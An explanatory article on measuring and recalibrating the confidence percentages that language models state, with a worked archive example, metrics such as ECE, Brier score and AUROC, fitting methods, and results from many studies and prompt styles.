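# Recalibrating the confidence percentages that language models state

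## What a stated confidence is and what a fitted map does to it

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can state how likely its answer is to be correct. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and a probability, the model may reply "Canberra, 97%". The 97% is its *stated confidence*. These numbers are often too high and sometimes too low. Recalibration replaces them with numbers that match how often the answers are right. It uses a *fitted map*, which is a function, estimated from graded answers, that converts a stated confidence into a corrected probability.

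Usually, someone sends questions to a model over a text connection, receives an answer and a confidence percentage for each, and has to decide which answers to accept. An archive might want the year of each of ten thousand scanned letters. Checking every answer by hand would defeat the purpose, and accepting every answer would let the mistakes through, so the archivist accepts the answers whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold and passes the rest to a person. The share of answers accepted without review is the *coverage*. An archivist who can tolerate one wrong year in five would naturally set the threshold at 80%, but that works only if answers stated at 80% confidence are right four times in five.

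### Why the percentage is often the only signal

A language model also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and researchers have long used these probabilities as a measure of confidence. Suppliers of commercial models often do not share them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had to estimate them by putting each question to the model ten times, because many closed models gave no per-token probabilities. Access is still limited. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request may ask for token probabilities only when the model's reasoning is switched off, which is possible with lighter models in the family but not with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The layer ignores any request for token probabilities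 and always returns an empty field in their place.

Repeated sampling remains possible, but asking ten times takes ten times as much compute as asking once. Any model that can follow an instruction can state a percentage in the same reply as its answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer each four-choice question with a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 means a pure guess. The paper notes that the number may only partly reflect the model's uncertainty, and may also reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request. That is a good reason to compare the percentages with graded answers before relying on them.

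### Two hundred graded answers

Suppose the archivist has compared 200 of the model's answers with the true year of each letter and marked each answer right or wrong. The figures are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30 points |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 25 points |
| 80% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 40 points |
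| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 30 points |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 points |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 20 points |
| All | 200 | 116 | 58% | 29 points |

The mean stated confidence is 87%, but the accuracy is 58%. With the threshold at 80%, the archivist would accept 170 answers, a coverage of 85%, and 66 of them would be wrong. That error rate of 39% is about twice what the archivist had in mind.

Graded answers like these, when used to fit a map, are called a *calibration set*. Testing the map requires different answers, because a map looks somewhat better on the answers used to fit it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why stated confidence tends to be too high, separates the two in the simplest way, fitting each map on half of a model's stated scores and measuring the result on the other half.

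### Measuring the levels

Probabilities are *calibrated* if, among the answers that get probability p, a fraction p are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which one expects 80 to be correct. A model is *overconfident* where its stated confidence is above its observed accuracy and *underconfident* where it is below. The archive's model is overconfident at all six levels.

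A *reliability diagram* graphs this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The archive's six points all lie below it, and the one at 80% confidence is furthest away. Guo and colleagues point out that these diagrams don't show how many answers each point represents. The archive's point at 60% confidence represents ten answers, so one more correct answer would have raised its accuracy from 30% to 40%.

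*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps with the group sizes as weights:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total number of answers. With the six stated levels as groups, the archive's ECE is (10 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.40 + 60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.20) / 200 = 58/200 = 0.29.

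Most authors instead group answers by equal slices of the scale. Guo and colleagues use fifteen slices, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten and warn that the result is sensitive to the choice. The choice makes no difference for the archive's raw percentages, because every stated level is higher than the accuracy at that level, so gaps within a slice never cancel. With any grouping, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, 0.87 − 0.58. Once some levels are too high and others too low, gaps can cancel and the ECE can depend on the grouping.

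The *Brier score* is computed without grouping answers. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. At the 90% level, the 36 correct answers contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the 24 wrong ones contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 19.8. The sum over all six levels is 61.9, and dividing by 200 gives 0.310, which is worse than 0.25, the score from stating 50% for every answer.

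The squares have a purpose. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, then giving it probability p costs on average

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, so stating the true probability gives the best average score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when the stated probability is exactly right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this term as a baseline. Blind guessing among four options at a stated 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and in their tests five of fifteen models scored worse than that.

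Applying the same formula to each stated level in the archive, with observed accuracy in place of q, splits the 0.310 into two parts. About 0.088 comes from differences between the stated levels and their observed accuracy. The other 0.221 would remain if each level were replaced by its observed accuracy, and no map that uses only the stated percentage can bring the total below 0.221 on these 200 answers.

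### Measuring the order

ECE and the Brier score both depend on the values of the percentages. The archivist also wants to know whether the percentages tend to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the percentages rank correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

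The archive has 116 correct and 84 wrong answers, giving 116 × 84 = 9,744 pairs. The correct answer has the higher stated confidence in 5,583 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2,313 (nearly a quarter), and the two are equal in 1,848. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (5,583 + 924) / 9,744 = 0.67, so the percentages help to sort the letters, but imperfectly.

The levels of stated confidences can be accurate when their order is useless, and the reverse. Tian and colleagues mention a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. Its ECE is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help sort right answers from wrong ones. The archivist could do much the same by writing 58% beside all 200 answers. In the opposite case, a model states 99% on each of its 116 correct answers and 98% on each of its 84 wrong ones. Its ECE is very poor, above 0.4, but its AUROC is 1 and a threshold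 of 99% separates right from wrong perfectly.

### What an increasing map leaves alone

Suppose the archivist tries a crude correction and subtracts 29 points from every percentage. The six levels become 31%, 41%, 51%, 61%, 66% and 71%.

| Treatment of the 200 percentages | ECE (by level) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.29 | 0.310 | 0.67 |
| 29 points off each | 0.051 | 0.225 | 0.67 |
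| 58% for every answer | 0 | 0.244 | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes most of the calibration error and brings the Brier score close to its floor of 0.221, but leaves AUROC unchanged. Writing 58% everywhere gives a better ECE but a worse Brier score and AUROC, so a low ECE by itself is weak evidence that a map is good. The ECE now also depends on how the levels are grouped, because some corrected levels are too high (51% against an observed 40%) and others too low (71% against 80%). With ten equal slices, 61% and 66% share a slice, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops from 0.051 to 0.045. With only two slices, split at 50%, it is 0.007.

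AUROC stays at 0.67 because the fitted map g is *strictly increasing*, meaning that a higher input always produces a higher output. For any correct answer with stated confidence c and any wrong answer with stated confidence w, g(c) > g(w) if c > w, g(c) = g(w) if c = w, and g(c) < g(w) if c < w. Each of the 9,744 pairs therefore keeps its result, whether win, tie or loss. AUROC depends only on the number of wins and ties, so it cannot change.

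The same argument applies to deciding which answers to accept and which to review. The answers that reach a threshold t before the map are exactly those that reach g(t) after it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that a strictly increasing map does not change the achievable combinations of coverage and error rate. The archivist who accepts answers stated at 95% or above gets 70 letters with 18 wrong, and after the subtraction gets the same 70 by accepting 66% or above. Shen summarizes this as "Calibration supplies semantics, not discrimination". A good map lets the archivist choose a threshold directly from the error rate they will tolerate. A map that gave each level its observed accuracy would assign 80% to the 30 answers stated at 100% and to no others, so the archivist would see that a limit of one error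 in five allows 15% coverage.

In Shen's measurements, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, got 33.7% of a set of grade-school science questions right, with an ECE of 0.497. A fitted map brought the ECE down to 0.022, but the model's AUROC was 0.522, barely above chance. The corrected percentages therefore describe its average performance very well and are close to useless for finding the third of its answers that are right. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses calibrated confidence to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. Its maps keep the order of the answers, so its method requires checking beforehand that higher confidence already goes with higher accuracy, at least roughly.

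The proof requires the map to be strictly increasing. If a map gives two stated levels the same output, wins and losses between them become ties, which can raise or lower AUROC slightly. A map that slopes downward reverses the order of the levels.

### Where the maps come from

Subtracting 29 points is a poor map in general, because it turns a stated 20% into a negative probability. The common smooth maps avoid this by working on the *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%, and the logit of a probability below 50% is minus the logit of its complement. Multiplying a logit or adding to it always gives a value that converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The scale also stretches the top end, where stated percentages cluster, so the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. A stated 100% has an infinite logit,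 so users of such a map must first change it to something like 99%.

These tools are older than language models. Weather forecasting was an early field for calibration, and *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* cites work on it from 1977. In machine learning, Platt's *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve to turn a classifier's raw scores, which had no meaning as probabilities, into probabilities. *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, is named after that work. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan followed with histogram binning in 2001, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its group, and *isotonic regression* in 2002, which finds the best-fitting map that never decreases, a staircase-shaped function.

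Guo and colleagues studied calibration in modern neural networks and found them far more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. They introduced *temperature scaling*, a map with one parameter that divides the logit by a constant. On a standard set of small images in 100 categories, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it did better overall on the image tasks than more flexible methods.

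Unlike the archivist, Guo and colleagues had the network's scores for all the categories. Temperature scaling worked on the whole list, so two images with the same top probability could end up with different corrected ones. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on a model called Laya that publishes such lists, describes a group of decisions whose median published confidence was 0.999. After temperature scaling, the middle 80% of the confidences in that group ran from 0.41 to 0.93. When a reply gives only one percentage, every answer stated at 95% must get the same corrected value, so temperature scaling becomes an ordinary increasing curve and the proof above applies to it.

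In 2023, Tian and colleagues applied the method to language models by fitting temperatures to percentages that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude had written as text. For ChatGPT on science exam questions, with one guess per question, this lowered their measure of calibration error from 0.234 to 0.084. The maps have changed little since. *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of quick uncertainty estimates for models accessed through a text interface, asks for a rating from 0 to 100 and fits Platt scaling and isotonic regression to it.

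## How stated percentages behave before correction

In the invented archive, the model's percentages were too high at every level, but right answers still tended to have higher percentages than wrong ones. Researchers often describe real language models the same way, as overconfident but useful for ranking answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, where they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each one. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly worded. The mean probability on the other 87 was 62%, but the model settled only nine (10%). It settled four of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of 75% or more and five of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.71. Nine successes are too few to estimate the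 AUROC precisely, and the percentages are forecasts rather than ratings of finished answers, because the model stated them before trying the problems.

Both halves of the description fail for some models and some questions.

### Too high on hard questions, sometimes too low on easy ones

For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-choice questions. They wrote the questions by hand and kept them private, so they could not have been in any model's training data. A quarter of the questions are about moving objects, a quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. Only someone who had been at the scene could answer the rest, such as one about the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question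 three times. A volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

The last column of the table shows the Brier score that a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence. This score is a(1 − a), by the formula in the previous section.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
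| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same score, far below the 0.1875 for blind guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had more right answers, but Claude Opus 4.6's percentages were a bigger improvement over giving every answer the same percentage. A user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better to write 55% beside every answer than to rely on the model's percentages.

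Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Several of the better models were also underconfident on the unanswerable ones, where they stated 25%, as for a pure guess, but picked the right option far more often than that. Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence in most uses, but it would still lead the archivist to check letters that need no checking.

Newer models did not always score better. Claude Sonnet's Brier score improved from 0.251 for version 4 to 0.183 for 4.5 and 0.145 for 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213) and 2.5 Flash (0.227). Size may be part of the reason, since the larger model of each generation scored better throughout the study.

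The gap between a model's mean stated confidence and its accuracy depends at least as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports this gap for twelve models on a standard set of tasks and a hard one. The table shows the results for five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −2.5 | +19.6 |
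| Gemini | +10.2 | +34.0 |
| GPT | +10.8 | +37.2 |
| DeepSeek | +15.7 | +33.1 |
| Llama | +25.2 | +49.2 |

All twelve models were overconfident on the hard tasks, and only Claude was underconfident on the standard ones. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and named it the hard-easy effect. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the simplest explanation is statistical. When confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it varies less than accuracy does, so it ends up too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

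A measurement of overconfidence is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how hard the questions were. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is hard by design, because the organizers considered only questions that several leading models had failed. When the test first appeared, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%, measured with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them. In late 2026, the top twelve entries on the leaderboard answered between 32% and 55% correctly, and their calibration errors, where given, ranged from 20% to 57%.

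Models can be underconfident on easy questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off pictures of charts. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time but stated a mean confidence of 89%. GPT-5.6 Sol was equally accurate and stated 98%, so it was almost exactly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right only 84% of the time.

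GPT-6 models gave probabilities that were too high in one test and too low in another. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on medical questions. In one set, the model gave its chosen option a probability of 0.9 or more on 93% of the questions. Where it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, only 41% of its answers were correct. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna gave probabilities below 0.90 for 37 of its answers to Spanish examination questions, but only three of those answers were wrong. Luna's probabilities came through a dedicated interface for decisions, so percentages in its written replies may behave differently.

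Shen's measurements on small models suggest why difficulty has such a large effect. Shen tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options repeat common misconceptions. For each question, the model gave the letter of its answer and its confidence as a whole number. Shen used 200 questions from each source to fit recalibration maps and tested on the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. The correct option always came first in Shen's version of TruthfulQA, so Shen shuffled the options before testing to prevent a model from getting a perfect score by always answering A.

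The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. In the Qwen family, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 34% at the smallest size to 92% at the largest, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose close to a nearly fixed stated percentage, and they did not state lower percentages when they were more likely to be wrong.

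### A few round numbers near the top

The percentages also cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its stated percentages. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of them.

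Models still favor high values when the scale is shorter. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, asked to rate its confidence in its labels for short texts from 0 to 9, used seven of the ten values and mostly chose 8 and 9. Stated confidence also doesn't reliably fall when the answer is wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten replies per question from each of three open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 50%, and the wrong ones also clustered near the top. In the most extreme case, reported by Kumaran (2026) in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B stated 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test.

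Some models are exceptions. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 stated percentages across the whole range, and its accuracy rose with its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's percentages clustered near 25% and between 80% and 100%.

A map can't separate answers with the same stated percentage, so a model that states only a few distinct percentages allows only a few thresholds. The archive's six levels allow a coverage of 15%, 35%, 65%, 85%, 95% or 100%, so an archivist with time to review exactly half the letters can't set a threshold to match. With the percentages from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strictest possible threshold accepts 68% of the answers, and 21% of those are wrong. Someone who can tolerate one error in ten therefore has no usable threshold, even after recalibration.

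Clustering also divides the graded answers unevenly. If three levels hold 90% of a calibration set of 200, all the other levels share 20 answers, which is little data for fitting the map there. The ECE becomes less reliable too, because it can depend on which group includes a value on the boundary between two groups. In the rheumatology tests, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, often gave probabilities exactly on such a boundary.

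### When the order carries little information

The eleven models Shen tested had AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.66, and those with fewer than 2 billion parameters were all near 0.5. High accuracy did not guarantee a high AUROC. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 89% of ARC-Challenge correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its percentages barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Larger models often have a higher AUROC. Dai and Wang report averages from 0.74 to 0.88 for their six models, but the 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to accept. That model was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it stated 100%, so its answers at 100% were hardly more accurate than the rest. If the answers are pooled, these figures imply an AUROC below 0.6. Averaging over three sets of questions probably explains only part of the difference. GPT-6 Sol reached 0.77 on a set of diagnostic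 questions in *Jev in Medicine* and 0.78 on rheumatology cases, the latter with a wide interval of 0.64 to 0.91.

The highest AUROCs come from trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions, but these figures are based on only eight and nine wrong answers. Before the researchers checked the grading by hand, several correct replies were marked wrong because they didn't match the list of accepted answers. This kind of error makes a correct, confident reply look overconfident.

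However, a model's size does not guarantee that its stated percentages will rank correct answers above wrong ones. Kumaran tested four models that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, AUROC was 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated percentages and 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' token probabilities. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed so much between models that the percentage mostly indicated which model had answered.

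The same model's stated confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well on one task and poorly on another. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.85 on one group of tasks and 0.67 on another, though its ECE was low on both (0.025 and 0.075). Some of the variation in AUROC may come from the tests themselves. A rough sense of difficulty is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions, but not when the questions are similarly difficult.

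### Where the high numbers come from

One suspected cause of poor calibration is the tuning that teaches a *base model*, first trained to continue text, to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of six open models for a percentage on each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The tuned version had the higher ECE for all six models. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE was 0.40 before tuning and 0.68 after. These figures are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong. The base models were also poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52, so tuning can't be the whole cause.

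Tuning often relies on a *reward model*, a second network that scores replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which such networks scored confident replies higher whether or not they were correct. Wang and colleagues examined why rewarding accurate percentages instead only partly solves the problem. In this kind of training, the model learns from the reward for each reply it tries, so it learns little about percentages it almost never states. If it states a given percentage with probability π, the training signal for that percentage is at most π times the difference between the best and worst expected rewards. A model that nearly always states 95% therefore gets almost no training signal for stating 40%. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy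 dropped by 39% but its mean confidence dropped by only 10%.

Another possible cause is that the model is rating its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers both as the model's earlier replies and as text the user had written. All six models stated higher percentages when the answers were presented as their own. The difference averaged 18 points and ranged from under 2 to 35.

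In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) hypothesize that when a model has little information on a subject, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. They call this hypothesis suggestibility. For example, a model might give 60% to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The confidences of competing answers should add up to no more than 100%, so a higher total is a sign of inflation. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across competing answers had a higher mean and median when its answer was wrong, as the hypothesis predicts. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model, many of the wrong answers had totals near zero, and the researchers took the confidence from the token probabilities of a yes-or-no reply, not from a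 written percentage.

Asking for a number may add to a model's overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number, mostly by picking 5, the top of the scale.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao and colleagues looked inside two models of about 3 billion parameters for the parts that raise the stated confidence. Each model answered factual questions and rated its answers from 0 to 99. The researchers took confident wrong answers, replaced each with the true answer, and reran the rating step, changing nothing else. They kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, then compared the network's internal values in the two runs to trace which connections carried the difference. Cutting 3,000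 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Within each model, mostly the same components mattered on three different sets of questions.

Adjusting the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence lowered the ECE on one of these sets from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. This is good evidence that specific parts of these networks inflate the stated confidence, but weaker evidence that the adjustment makes it more informative, which a low ECE alone can't show. The researchers also found these components using unusual cases, in which the model stated lower confidence in the correct answer than in its own wrong answer. Users who have only text access to a model can't make such adjustments.

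Kumaran questions whether the stated percentage is mainly an estimate of correctness. A model answered a question and stated its confidence, then later saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a user or reply "I don't know". The percentages predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC. Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. If this holds generally, much of the variation in stated percentages reflects how willing the model is to stand by an answer and will be only weakly related to accuracy.

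## Asking for the percentage: one answer, several guesses or step by step

The confidence a model states depends partly on how the user asks for it. Researchers have mostly compared six ways of asking. The table shows each one as a short prompt for dating one of the archive's letters.

| Way of asking | Prompt, in short | What the archivist keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and probability together | "Give the year of this letter and the chance that you are right." | The year and its percentage |
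| Probability in a second turn | "Give the year of this letter." After the reply: "How likely is that year to be right?" | The year, and the percentage from the second reply |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses at the year, with a probability for each." | The guess with the highest probability, and that probability |
| Reasoning first | "Explain your reasoning, then give the year and the chance that you are right." | The year and the percentage at the end |
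| Confidence per step | "Break the problem into steps, rate your confidence in each, then give the year." | The year, and the product of the step percentages |
| Fresh chat | In a new conversation that shows the letter and the model's year: "How likely is this year to be right?" | The year, and the percentage from the new conversation |

Research on people inspired two of these prompts. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their first answer, so Tian and colleagues had models list several guesses. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the fresh chat because people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's answer than in their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give another reason to try it, since all six models they tested stated lower percentages for answers that appeared to come from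 the user.

### Why products shrink

Suppose a model divides the dating of a letter into five steps and states 95% confidence in each. If the steps fail independently and the year is right only when every step is right, the probability that the year is right is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With ten steps, it is about 0.60.

Multiplying therefore lowers high percentages, which helps when a model is overconfident, but the size of the drop depends on how many steps the model divides its work into. Three steps at 92% give 0.779 and five steps at 95% give 0.774, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps has a lower percentage. The assumptions behind the product are also doubtful, because one misread postmark can spoil several steps at once and a later step can reveal an earlier mistake.

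Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, studied a confidence score that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most closely related to the answer. They found that the number of tokens can matter more than their probabilities. When they replaced all the probabilities with one constant, so that the score depended only on the number of tokens, the ECE generally fell. If step percentages behave the same way, their product partly measures the length of the solution.

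Products do have the advantage of taking more distinct values. If a model only ever states 90%, 95% or 100%, rating its answer once gives three possible values, while multiplying its ratings for five steps gives 21.

### One guess or four, before and after fitting

Most later comparisons of prompts start from the experiment by Tian and colleagues. They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. To correct the percentages, they divided each set into five parts, fitted a temperature on one part and tested it on the other four. They repeated this for each part and averaged the results. The table shows their results on SciQ when the model gave its answer and probability together.

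| Model | Guesses | ECE as stated | ECE after fitting | Brier score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.214 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.209 |
| Claude 1 | 1 | 0.265 | 0.103 | 0.247 |
| Claude 1 | 4 | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.226 |
| Claude 2 | 1 | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.201 |
| Claude 2 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.216 |
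| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 0.196 | 0.053 | 0.239 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.229 |

For GPT-4, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. Fitting a temperature removed most of this difference, leaving an ECE of 0.084 for one guess and 0.059 for four. On average across the five models, asking for four guesses lowered the ECE by 0.135 before fitting but by only 0.023 after it. The mean Brier score after fitting was 0.213 for both prompts.

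After fitting, GPT-4 and Claude 2 had better Brier scores with one guess, and the other three models had better scores with four. These differences are hard to interpret because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, and asking for four guesses can change which answer the model ranks first. With several guesses, the temperature also acts on the whole list of probabilities, so it can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

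Fitting helps little when the percentages are already accurate. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE with one guess rose from 0.024 to 0.038 after fitting. The paper describes its ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these values may not be comparable with those in other papers.

Tian and colleagues also report a measure they call AUC, which is easy to mistake for AUROC. Their AUC is the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage. It is computed by ranking the answers by confidence, finding the accuracy of the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to all of them, and averaging these accuracies. For the archive's 200 answers, their AUC is 0.70 and the AUROC is 0.67. If the percentages carried no information, the AUROC would be 0.5, but their AUC would equal the archive's accuracy, 0.58. GPT-4's AUC of 0.937 on TriviaQA therefore partly reflects how many questions it got right.

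Asking the model to reason first did not consistently help. ChatGPT gave its answer with or without a written explanation, then stated the probability in a second turn. With the explanation, its ECE was slightly lower on all three datasets before fitting but higher on all three after fitting. On SciQ, the explanation lowered ECE from 0.340 to 0.323 before fitting and raised it from 0.203 to 0.246 after. Tian and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning in the same reply as the probability, or just before the probability in the second turn, and found no consistent improvement.

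When ChatGPT gave one guess on SciQ, asking for the probability in a second turn made it less well calibrated. The ECE after fitting was 0.203, compared with 0.084 when ChatGPT gave the answer and probability in the same turn. With two guesses, both methods had a Brier score of 0.201 after fitting.

### Better answers, less useful percentages

Xiong and colleagues tested similar prompts on tasks that need more reasoning. The table shows GPT-3.5's mean results across five sets of questions, which cover mathematics, dates, general knowledge, law and business ethics. The last column gives its accuracy on only the mathematics set, GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems.

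| Way of asking | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and probability together | 51% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 28% |
| Reasoning first | 67% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 80% |
| Confidence per step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 76% |
| Several guesses | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 | 23% |

Asking for several guesses gave the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC, but also the fewest correct answers. Asked only for guesses and probabilities, GPT-3.5 did not work through the problems, and it got 23% of the GSM8K questions right instead of 80%. Anyone who chose this prompt for its ECE would have had to catch far more wrong answers.

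Having the model reason before answering lowered the ECE mainly by raising its accuracy. The stated percentages stayed between 80% and 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. GPT-4 on GSM8K is an extreme case. When it gave its answer and probability together, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.81. When it reasoned first, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE fell to 0.064, but its AUROC fell to 0.5 because identical percentages can't rank answers.

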